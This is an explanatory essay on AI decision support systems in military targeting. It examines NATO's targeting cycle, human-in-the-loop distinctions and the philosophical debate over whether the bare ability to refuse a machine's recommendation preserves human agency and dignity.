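# Does the ability to refuse a machine's targeting recommendation preserve human agency?

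## What happens when a machine recommends a target and a person decides?

In military targeting, a decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends people or objects to attack, leaving a person to approve or decline. Armed forces have used simpler tools of this kind for decades. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out that air defence crews have long had software to help them detect objects in the sky. Newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The reported use of these systems in Gaza and Ukraine has drawn wide attention. Human agency is a person's capacity to choose and to act on the choice. The dispute about these systems is over what that agency requires beyond the option to decline a recommendation.

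Armed forces want these systems mainly for speed and volume. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. One officer approving them all around the clock would have about 29 seconds for each. Fifty officers on duty at all times would have 24 minutes per target, so the time for a decision depends on staffing as well as on the software. In April 2026, the United States approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that such targeting may outpace the people who have to check it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,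 critics warn* (2026).

### From sensor data to strike

In a hypothetical case, software compares satellite images, intercepted communications and truck movements, finds that the pattern at a warehouse on the edge of a town resembles that of known ammunition stores, and recommends the warehouse as a target. The next steps vary between armed forces. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a six-phase cycle that gives a fair idea of how a planned strike proceeds, although the United States entered ten reservations to the text.

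Some choices come before anyone looks at the warehouse. In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and works within broad sets of targets that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, has approved. "Military supply and storage" is one possible set. If the Council has not approved it, the warehouse should not advance in the targeting process.

In phase 2, target development, intelligence staff establish what the building is, exactly where it stands, what it does for the enemy and how much that matters. An analyst who discovers that the trucks carry flour can say no at this stage with little consequence for anyone. Other intelligence staff then check the quality of the evidence, and a legal adviser reviews the target. The adviser can object, but under NATO's doctrine the adviser supports the commander, who remains responsible for targeting. A validation board, chaired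 by the commander or a delegate, decides whether to add the warehouse to the list of validated targets. The board may instead put it on a restricted list, which limits when or how anyone may attack it. If the building turns out to be legally protected, or if policy rules out an attack, it belongs on the no-strike list.

In phase 3, planners look for a suitable weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the deaths, injuries and destruction that the strike would cause incidentally. They may conclude that the force has no lawful means of destroying the building. In phase 4, the commander sees the options and the remaining risks and can "approve or cancel the engagement", which is the decision most people have in mind when they picture a human in charge. Once the commander approves the final list, it counts as a formal order to the subordinate commands, and anyone who refuses after that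 is departing from an order rather than turning down a proposal.

People can still stop the strike in phase 5, when the subordinate commands plan and carry it out. A member state can withhold its aircraft. Those who carry out the attack must rely on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained, and they should cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both are legal grounds, so a pilot who believes the strike is lawful but still does not want to carry it out is in a more awkward position. Phase 6 assesses the damage and may end in a recommendation to strike again, which sends the warehouse back through the cycle.

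NATO distinguishes deliberate targeting, which is planned, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. For the most urgent targets, commanders write a table in advance that sets out who may approve an attack, how certain the identification must be and how much collateral damage is acceptable. In one sample entry, the instruction for a loaded missile launcher within range of NATO forces is to engage it immediately with any available asset. The legal limits stay the same, and the doctrine calls for timely access to a legal adviser. But the person with authority to approve the attack may be much lower in the hierarchy, and several separate chances to refuse may be reduced to one.

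Software can enter this process at more than one point, which makes the human checks harder to count. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that decision support systems may nominate targets, help choose munitions, track a target before the attack and assess the damage afterwards. A commander in phase 4 may therefore be checking one program's recommendation against another program's estimate. A person can decline only what appears on the screen, and software that ranks targets influences which ones people consider. For reasons like these, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang keep the usual name, "decision support systems", but warn against assuming that the systems always "support" their users.

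### Decision support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. There is no internationally agreed definition, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes how the term remains contested even within the Pentagon's own debate. The contrast with a decision support system is clear in principle, and Blanchard and Bruun base it on who executes the decision. People who send out an autonomous weapon have made a general decision, for example to attack radar stations of a certain type, and the weapon applies it to a particular radar station. With a decision support system, a person makes the particular decision. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore lead directly to an attack, whereas a false recommendation does harm only if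 somebody acts on it.

The same weapon system can be used with or without a person deciding on each engagement. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. How much an army's operators decide therefore depends on how the army has configured the system and on its rules for using force, as well as on which system it has bought.

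Three phrases describe the operator's position, and American usage gives them fairly exact meanings.

- A person is **in the loop** when the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) counts "fire and forget" weapons here, since a person has picked the target even if the missile then finds its own way.
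- A person is **on the loop** when the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement.
- A person is **out of the loop** when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also gives "full autonomy" as a name for this.

In practice, the first two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates, falls asleep or walks away, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. A decision support system that asks its user to approve or decline a recommendation puts the user in the loop, so not responding ought to have the same effect as refusing.

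Phrases such as "human in the loop" are more common in speeches than in rules. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said he thought it well within current policy to insist on a human in any decision with lethal effect on another human. A news outlet wrongly reported this as an official requirement. The directive then in force neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and it did not contain the phrase, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The revised version requires, among other things, an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*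 (2026).

International negotiators usually use the term "meaningful human control" for the contested standard of how far people must direct machines' use of force. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky use it narrowly to mean that a person in or on the loop can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that most agree control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the final moment, but have struggled to say what else it should include.

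### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

International humanitarian law governs how armed conflicts are fought, whichever side started them. Three of its rules do most of the work in targeting.

Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. NATO's doctrine presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action, but the United States rejects the view that the law requires this presumption.

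Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A strike that kills civilians may therefore be lawful, and somebody has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, even though the two have no common unit.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off an attack that turns out to break the other rules. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the time.

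A lawful target is a person or object that international humanitarian law permits, but does not oblige, a party to attack. If the warehouse does hold ammunition and the strike would satisfy all three rules, the commander may still decide not to attack, out of mercy, to save a bomb, or for no stated reason. Under NATO's procedures, targeting guidance may be stricter than the law but never looser, and targets on the restricted list remain valid even though the commander has limited what anyone may do to them. This freedom not to attack lawful targets is central to Shany and Shereshevsky's case for human control. A particular soldier may have less discretion, however, because a superior may order an attack that the law merely allows.

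### Two buttons

Suppose an operator sees one recommended target at a time on a screen and can press "approve" or "decline". The operator has the authority to press either button, and pressing "decline" stops the strike. But the commander expects approvals, reads out the day's total every evening, and asks anyone who declined a target to justify it in front of the other operators.

This operator has the formal ability to refuse, meaning the authority and the technical means to decline, whatever the consequences. The commander's habits reduce the operator's freedom from pressure, which is the degree to which a choice is not driven by threats, hierarchy, peers, workload, haste or habitual deference. A kinder commander would increase that freedom even if the operator's controls stayed the same.

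A long queue of recommendations may pressure an operator to approve them, much as a superior can. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead an operator to press "approve" almost by reflex, even without feeling any pressure.

Shany and Shereshevsky hold that a person who can refuse a machine's targeting recommendation keeps human agency, because they judge agency by the formal ability to choose, whatever the motive for using it and however strong the pressure against doing so. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, sets a more demanding test: people must also be able to understand and reasonably foresee the system's effects, and have the time and space to deliberate. By that test, an operator who can decline a recommendation may still have too little agency.

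## Why might the bare option of not shooting matter?

Shany and Shereshevsky assume that an autonomous weapon can follow international humanitarian law as well as soldiers do, or better. They still argue for human control, because an autonomous weapon leaves nobody in a position to let a lawful target live. Their examples come from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses five soldiers who could have shot an enemy and did not.

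### Soldiers who held their fire

Walzer's cases are known as the "naked soldiers" because the enemy in them is, for example, taking a bath or enjoying the sun. The best known comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of a trench, presumably with a message for an officer, and ran along the top of the parapet half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admits he was a poor shot and would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards, but he says the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature".

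The runner was still a combatant while holding up his trousers, and Walzer accepts that the laws of war allowed all five soldiers to fire. He still thinks that their refusals go "to the heart of the war convention", because saying that someone has a right to life means recognising a fellow creature whose person is as valuable as one's own. Shany and Shereshevsky put more weight on the soldiers' ability to step outside the roles that the war had given them than on their reasons for doing so.

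Heyns (2017), a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, adds the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who had the chance to shoot down a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it.

Heyns uses the case to distinguish two thresholds. An attack must be lawful, and a human being must then judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. Someone who stops at the second threshold thinks "It's lawful, but it's awful", and does not go ahead. An autonomous weapon removes that threshold. If manufacturers calibrate such weapons to use all the force that the law allows, which Heyns thinks the arms market may encourage, the weapons will kill people whom soldiers would have spared. Orwell could lawfully have shot the man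 he spared, but the usual argument for law-abiding machines overlooks such people. As Schieman points out, it assumes that soldiers who follow the laws of war act morally, or at least avoid acting immorally.

### Leveringhaus on the ability to do otherwise

In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2016) bases an argument about agency on this kind of case. He describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. The weapons lack "the ability to do otherwise", which in war means the ability not to shoot.

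In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) later restates the mechanism more clearly. He calls the programmer's general decision a macro-choice and the weapon's selection of one combatant rather than another a micro-choice, which nobody may be able to predict or explain. Once the weapon has selected someone, it attacks, whereas a soldier who has selected the same person can still lower the rifle. Removing people from the point at which a weapon delivers force therefore makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill.

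Leveringhaus writes that human agency "consists in refusing to carry out an order". The sensible reading is that agency includes the capacity to refuse, since the literal one would mean that a soldier who obeys has no agency. He also assumes for the sake of argument that a machine could reliably tell combatants from everyone else, though he considers this unrealistic. If it could not, we could object to it for simpler reasons.

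Leveringhaus considers an objection to his own view. On the standard view of the ethics of war, combatants have no right not to be killed by the other side during the fighting. If the man with the trousers had no right to be spared, it is not obvious why it matters that somebody could spare him. Leveringhaus answers that rights are not always the only moral consideration. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and many combatants who have done nothing die merely because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. Pity, empathy or mercy can be good reasons not to kill a person who has no right to be spared.

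This explains well why sparing people is sometimes valuable. It does less to explain why the option not to shoot matters when nobody uses it, or when somebody uses it out of boredom. Shany and Shereshevsky need to explain that too, because they value the choice itself and leave aside whether a refusal needs a moral motive.

### From compassion to open outcomes

Shany and Shereshevsky rest their case on the soldier's capacity to choose, which exists whatever the soldier feels, although an argument from compassion would be easier to make. Arguments from compassion invite the reply that soldiers also feel anger and fear. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives three versions of this reply: compassion is irrelevant to whether an attack complies with the law, the harm done by stress and anger in combat far outweighs compassion's benefits, and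 compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results. Shany and Shereshevsky see merit in the appeal to compassion, but they do not want their case to depend on whether soldiers' good emotions outweigh their bad ones.

Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets and never commands them.
2. When a person makes the targeting decision, that person can decline, for any reason or for none, so the outcome stays open until the attack.
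3. Open outcomes matter to the dignity of both the attacker and the target.
4. An autonomous weapon without meaningful human control closes the outcome, because nobody can decline once it is at work.

It follows that even a weapon that complies perfectly with the law takes away something of moral value, and this is a reason to require human control regardless of the weapon's error rate.

Shany and Shereshevsky call the claim about the law uncontested and add a second concern. Under the laws of war, violence is a compromise with a bad situation, and the freedom not to attack helps keep wars from becoming total, even when both sides attack only lawful targets. Machines that attacked every lawful target they found would replace the selective use of permitted force with constant, full use.

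But the law gives this permission to those higher up the chain of command as well as to the soldier with the rifle. A government could use it when writing the weapon's target list, for example by leaving out messengers and army cooks. The law's permission is therefore a reason to want restraint somewhere in the chain, but it does not show that a person must make the final choice at the moment of the attack. To show that, Shany and Shereshevsky need the claim about dignity.

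On the attacker's side, they borrow from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. A soldier who can depart from the script of the war is more than an instrument of it. This fits Orwell in Spain well enough, but it fits less well when an autonomous weapon replaces the soldier altogether, since a soldier who has stayed at home has no battlefield script to depart from. Heyns suggests a way around this problem by placing the loss with the people on whose behalf the weapon kills. Their dignity includes making moral choices and answering for the results, and a technology that makes the choice unnecessary may take that away.

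For the target, the option of not shooting may matter because it leaves room for hope. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that a dignified life includes the sense that no one's future is decided in advance, and that a person facing a human enemy can at least believe that his fate is not sealed. Heyns concedes that in modern warfare the target often has no real chance of appealing to anyone's humanity, but he thinks it matters that the possibility has never disappeared completely.

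Several writers doubt that dignity can support this argument. In *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cantrell (2019) quotes Paul Scharre, who draws on his own experience of combat to describe the many horrible ways people already die in war. Scharre finds no legal, ethical or historical tradition of giving enemies a dignified death. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against human dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and advises opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

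Scharre's examples, such as machine-gun fire and sinking ships, concern the manner of dying. They mostly don't address Shany and Shereshevsky's claim, which is about whether anyone could have decided otherwise. Leveringhaus gives a more relevant example, in which an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions and kills whoever is there. Nobody chose that particular victim, and nobody thinks the operator violated the victim's dignity. Leveringhaus concludes that a machine's micro-choice does not violate dignity either, so he rests his own argument on agency alone.

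### A weapon that spares people at random

Suppose engineers build an autonomous weapon that identifies lawful targets perfectly but spares one in ten of them at random. Nobody can predict whether it will kill the man with the trousers, so he has a real chance of surviving and can hope. If dignity requires open outcomes, this weapon provides them, perhaps more often than a platoon of determined soldiers would.

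The outcome may be uncertain even without the random number generator. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, calls a weapon "autonomous" only if it is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. Shany and Shereshevsky write that autonomous weapons make outcomes fixed, but if "fixed" means predictable, that is wrong about many of the weapons they have in mind.

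They discuss a case similar to a lottery, though not a lottery itself, in which a weapon imitates human restraint and sometimes holds its fire when the law would let it shoot. They concede that such a weapon would weaken the part of their argument that relies on the law's permissive structure. They are less sure how it would affect the part about agency, because every act of restraint would follow from the program. They also see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a machine that copied human behaviour might also copy fear, revenge and hatred.

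Cantrell would like to see something similar built. His weapon would use non-lethal means by default and kill only under conditions people had set beforehand. On patrol with an infantry squad, for instance, it might be allowed to kill if a squad member was about to be captured. Armies have a poor record of showing mercy on a large scale, and Cantrell thinks such weapons could improve on it. He judges mercy mainly by how many people survive. Leveringhaus would answer that the weapon is still carrying out its instructions, and that better instructions do not give it the ability to refuse them.

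The complaint that everything follows from the program has some force against Cantrell's rule-following weapon, but much less against the lottery, because no program settles in advance whom a lottery will spare. Shany and Shereshevsky could make a stronger case by giving up the idea that openness is valuable in itself and arguing instead that what matters is *somebody's* being able to decide, with the open outcome only a by-product. In the lottery, nobody decides about the man on the parapet. He has a chance of surviving but no one to plead with, and Heyns's remarks about appealing to the enemy's humanity suggest that he means the hope of persuading someone.

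This repair saves the argument but weakens the part that concerns the target. Shany and Shereshevsky count "sheer whim" as a good enough reason for sparing someone. If a soldier tossed a coin to decide whether to shoot each enemy he saw, they would have to say that he kept his agency, since he chose to toss the coin and could ignore it, but that a machine sparing half its targets at random had none. That position is consistent, but the enemy soldiers would face the same odds in both cases and could not tell the difference. Either that part of the argument needs a person who might respond to the target as a human being, which brings compassion back in, or the option of not shooting matters mainly for the attacker.

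### The person who sends the weapon

Heller objects more directly that people who complain that machines "decide" to kill are treating the machines as if they were human. An autonomous weapon executes targeting rules that people gave it before its activation. When it kills someone, the person who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) makes the related argument that other critics of these weapons presuppose something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

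Sparrow, who supports a ban, sees the same weakness in his own argument. He argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but admits that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the people who send the robot are instead using it to kill, the argument must rely on social conventions about what respect requires. He thinks these conventions are still enough to support a ban.

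Shany and Shereshevsky ask what morally distinguishes a soldier's decision to attack from that of programmers who have enabled a weapon to carry out only lawful attacks. Their answer is that the soldier might have a change of heart at the last minute. On this point, they and Leveringhaus can accept most of what Heller says. Leveringhaus agrees that the programmer, not the machine, decides to take life. But the programmer cannot take the decision back when the weapon finds a particular person.

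An officer might activate an autonomous weapon at noon, with instructions to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley until six. At five o'clock, a man runs across the valley with a rifle under one arm, holding up his trousers with his free hand. The officer has made a decision about people with rifles in the valley, but not about this man, because she does not know that he exists. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, questions whether programming such a weapon can be the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller himself grants that nobody can know beforehand each target that an autonomous weapon will engage.

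Heyns supports the distinction with two comparisons from law. Many people regard a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider the individual case. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court relied partly on the passengers' dignity. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because parliament had decided about a category of people before an actual emergency forced anyone to decide.

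The comparisons show that choosing a rule and choosing in a particular case can be morally different acts, but they are weaker evidence about combatants. A prisoner awaiting sentence is harmless, and the judge has time. Under the laws of war, as Heyns notes elsewhere in the article, commanders may target people by category without identifying individuals, so deciding about a category is an ordinary part of lawful warfare.

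The difference between the officer and the soldier is also one of degree. An artillery operator cannot call back a shell and may know nothing about the person it will hit. With autonomous weapons, hours may also pass between the decision and a death, and one decision may lead to many deaths. If the officer watches the valley on a screen and can call off each attack, much of the difference disappears. She is then on the loop, which is enough for meaningful human control as Shany and Shereshevsky define it. Their reply to Heller therefore shows that an officer who merely sends the weapon lacks an option that Orwell had. It doesn't settle how much that option is worth, which becomes a pressing question if keeping the option means that more people die.

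### When machines would save lives

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, which Heyns sets out fairly though he opposes them, starts from a robot's lack of fear of dying. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once to survive. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon, which could save many civilians over many encounters. The soldier's freedom is also wider than the naked-soldier stories suggest, since someone who can choose to spare a lawful target can also choose to shoot an unlawful one.

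However, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could save some people and kill others. Suppose that in a hypothetical campaign soldiers would kill 50 civilians by mistake and let go 20 enemy fighters whom they could lawfully have shot, while autonomous weapons would kill 10 civilians and let nobody go. The weapons would save 40 civilians but kill 20 fighters whom the soldiers would have let go, a net gain of 20 lives. If the soldiers would have let 60 fighters go, the weapons would cause a net loss of 20 lives. Anyone who thinks the fighters' lives count therefore cannot choose between soldiers and autonomous weapons by comparing civilian deaths alone.

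Leveringhaus accepts that his argument may be outweighed if autonomous weapons would still save more lives. Using one against an enemy combatant breaks no obligation to that combatant, so his argument cannot forbid giving up human agency to save enough lives. He insists that replacing human agency is still a loss, that the humanitarian gains must be high to justify it, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want the weapons. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, puts the burden on opponents, arguing that there are strong moral reasons to develop the weapons and that any argument against them must outweigh those reasons.

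Leveringhaus also remarks that an objection based on dignity would be stronger than his, because under moral theories that do not judge acts only by their results, nobody may trade a person's dignity for better overall results. Shany and Shereshevsky do base their objection on dignity, but they concede that other considerations could override it, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They refer to threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results unless the consequences of avoiding them would be bad enough. They claim that their argument "significantly raises" the bar for justifying autonomous weapons on practical grounds.

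Heyns concedes less. Human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even where more of it would make people safer. Heyns would treat machines with power over life and death the same way, because he thinks the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival. The comparison with torture is difficult for him because the victim of torture has a right not to be tortured, while a combatant killed by a machine had, on the usual view, no right to be spared by the enemy. Heyns has to argue that the combatant still has a separate right not to die by a machine's decision, and that argument depends on the claims about dignity that Scharre, Sharkey and Leveringhaus dispute.

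The more modest position of Leveringhaus and of Shany and Shereshevsky is easier to defend. It would count against an autonomous weapon only slightly better than soldiers at avoiding civilian deaths, but it might allow one that would save thousands of people. It gives a government little guidance, though, because none of the three says how many lives a weapon would have to save to be acceptable.

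## Does a refusal need a moral motive to count?

For Shany and Shereshevsky, a refusal does not need a moral motive to count, because they value "the mere ability to choose". Most other objections to autonomous weapons depend on what the person deciding thinks or feels. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, warned that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that the Committee did not explicitly mention choice.

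### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. They also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a program could follow, but the argument about motive would apply even to a machine that got every decision right. It starts from an old idea in the ethics of war, found in Augustine and Aquinas, that a soldier should kill for the right reasons as well as kill the right people. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness, and a machine has none of these.

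The argument relies on imagined soldiers who break no rules. One joins a just war because he hates the ethnic group that the invading army belongs to. Another is a sociopath who doesn't see harming other people as a reason to hold back. Both kill only lawful targets, yet most of us would be uneasy about sending them. Armies cannot screen out every such recruit, but deliberately sending large numbers of them would be harder to excuse, and a state that deploys autonomous weapons does so deliberately.

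Purves and his co-authors do not think that this settles the question. In their view, a machine's lack of reasons always counts against using it, but fewer mistakes could outweigh that. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would select whom to kill, while an ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Hardly anyone would prefer the ordinary mine for that reason, which suggests that the objection carries little weight when lives are at stake.

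Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, bases a reply on the point that a machine unable to act for the right reasons is also unable to act for the wrong ones. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, so Young thinks it morally preferable to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong ones. If reasons were all that mattered, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the machines, and even that preference could be outweighed if the machines saved lives.

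Young's conclusion depends on how much worse hatred is than having no reason. Suppose soldiers lawfully kill 100 enemy fighters, 90 of them for good reasons and 10 out of hatred, while autonomous weapons would kill the same 100 for no reason. On a simple tally, the weapons are morally better only if the gap between hatred and no reason is more than nine times the gap between no reason and a good one. Someone could instead hold that avoiding evil motives always takes priority, but they would need to defend that view. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the original argument as unsound.

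### The martial contract

Purves and Jenkins, two of the three original authors, later conceded that their argument "cuts both ways". They tried to repair it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, by basing it on the kind of being that does the killing rather than on the soldier's motive.

Their "martial contract" is meant to explain the standard view that soldiers, whether on the just or the unjust side, do not wrong the enemy soldiers they kill. Each soldier gives up a claim against being attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and in return gains permission to attack them. Nobody signs this contract, but volunteers accept it by taking on the role. It rests on a general duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, much as a tourist has to obey the local police. Soldiers do not give up their right to life altogether,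 since that would allow anybody to kill them.

A person can hand over a claim of this kind only to someone able to bear duties in return. An executive, for example, cannot pass his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Bearing duties requires, among other things, appreciating what a life is worth to the person living it. Skerker and colleagues think that people get this appreciation from knowing that they will die and from caring about their own projects. A machine can follow the rules of war, but it cannot understand them as moral rules or see why they matter more than the rules of a game. The enemy has therefore given it no permission, and an officer who sends it is passing on a permission given only to her. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her papers has not let him send them to another firm. A volunteer cannot reasonably resent an enemy soldier for wounding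 him, but could reasonably resent an officer who sent a robot to do it.

This deals with Young's reply, because the contract requires only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons. A soldier who shoots out of hatred on a particular day still has that capacity, so the contract holds. The contract does not cover every human being, however. Skerker and colleagues say that an army of children, or of sociopaths who enjoy killing, would wrong its victims just as an army of trained dogs would.

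One ability on their list closely resembles the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky prize. A morally mature person can judge whether to use a right when no duty forbids it, as when a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. Sparing a lawful target is the same kind of restraint. But the landlord shows maturity because of her reason for waiting. If she had merely forgotten to send the notice, the tenant would be just as safe, but we would learn nothing about the landlord's character.

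The contract has weak points. Many philosophers reject the moral equality of soldiers, and the paper makes its case only for volunteers, leaving aside the harder argument about conscripts. It aims to explain why people find killing by robot grotesque, but one of its three authors admits to finding such killing no worse than killing by a terrorist.

A more serious difficulty is whether the officer hands over her permission at all. If the weapon is a tool, she does the killing and the contract is intact. If it is sophisticated enough to apply the rules of war, perhaps it is a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues answer that a weapon could make fewer factual mistakes and errors of execution than soldiers do without understanding anything about morality. That is plausible, and it shows that an accurate weapon need not be a moral agent, but it doesn't settle whether the weapon or the officer chooses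 the target.

Shifting the decision to the weapon's designers does not help. Skerker and colleagues read *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* as holding the designers responsible for the deaths, and they reply that soldiers have no reciprocal relationship with designers. If such a relationship existed, soldiers threatened by an aircraft could justifiably kill a retired engineer who had worked on it thirty years earlier.

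Heller's example of the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of the Cold War, illustrates the difficulty. The mine used sound to detect submarines and distinguish enemy vessels from friendly ones, and it automatically fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine in range. Heller counts it among weapons that armed forces have long deployed without ethical objection. If the mine chose its targets, it would have wronged any crew it sank, and if it was only a tool, the contract needs a way to distinguish tools from weapons that choose. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply to Heller that the weapons now worrying critics identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and act with much more autonomy. That is a difference of degree, but the enemy either has or has not given up the claim.

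### Mercy and cruelty

Heller claims that anger in combat does more harm than compassion does good, and he cites research on soldiers to support this. In one study, angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick, hit and insult non-combatants and to damage property unnecessarily. Anger also leads people to blame someone who had nothing to do with its cause.

Heller thinks mercy does little to prevent killing. He cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, and says that compassion cannot prevent mistakes. This overstates the point, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter may still spare him out of pity. Heller also relies on figures from Vietnam, according to which about 90 per cent of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat. The rest were not necessarily merciful. Some were presumably frightened or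 had no clear shot. Shany and Shereshevsky could still count those who held back out of fear.

Mercy toward an enemy can also harm others. In one of Walzer's cases, from Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country.

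The evidence on cruelty is good evidence that soldiers' emotions do harm, but weaker evidence that machines would remove that harm. Heller points to 20 places where, by one project's count, armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Where such killing is a policy, its planners would not buy weapons designed to prevent it. Heller mentions proposals to build the basic rules of war into weapons so that no operator or commander could override them, but a government planning a massacre would have to choose to install those rules.

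Schwarz and Renic answer Heller differently. They know of no critic whose argument depends on people in war being even mostly good. They object that a machine has no idea of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death, and no sensitivity to anyone's vulnerability. They see the laws of war as flawed rules for flawed people. "Humanity is an endless disappointment in war," they write, but they suspect that we will miss it. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with ideal machines. His evidence that software will recognise weapons well includes a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels.

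This answers the charge of romanticism against the critics, and the complaint about the scanner is fair, though it matters less as the software improves. But the argument does not answer Heller's point about cruelty. A cruel soldier understands vulnerability, because cruelty requires knowing what pain is. Understanding what a death means gives a sadist a reason to go on, though it gives other people a reason to stop. To explain why this understanding is worth keeping, Schwarz and Renic would have to address how people use it.

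### The driver and the three operators

Three operators at different headquarters receive the same recommendation to strike an enemy army driver, who is alone on an empty road changing a wheel on his truck. The strike would be lawful. The first operator watches him struggle with the jack, feels sorry for him and declines. The second is bored and declines because approving would mean watching the road for another half-hour to assess the damage. The third declines for no reason and could just as easily have approved.

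The driver survives in all three cases. Heller would look at the consequences, including whatever the driver goes on to do for his army. Those are the same each time, so on this view the first operator's refusal is no better for being motivated by pity.

On the view of Purves and colleagues, the first refusal is the best because the operator spared the driver for the reason that makes sparing him good, which is that he is a person with a life to lose. The other two refusals reach the same result by luck, but they do not wrong the driver, because the demand for right reasons applies to killing and not to sparing someone. Their view counts much more heavily against the bored operator's approvals. If declining had meant more work, she would have approved to get her coffee break, the driver would have died, and by this test her approval would have been no better than a machine's.

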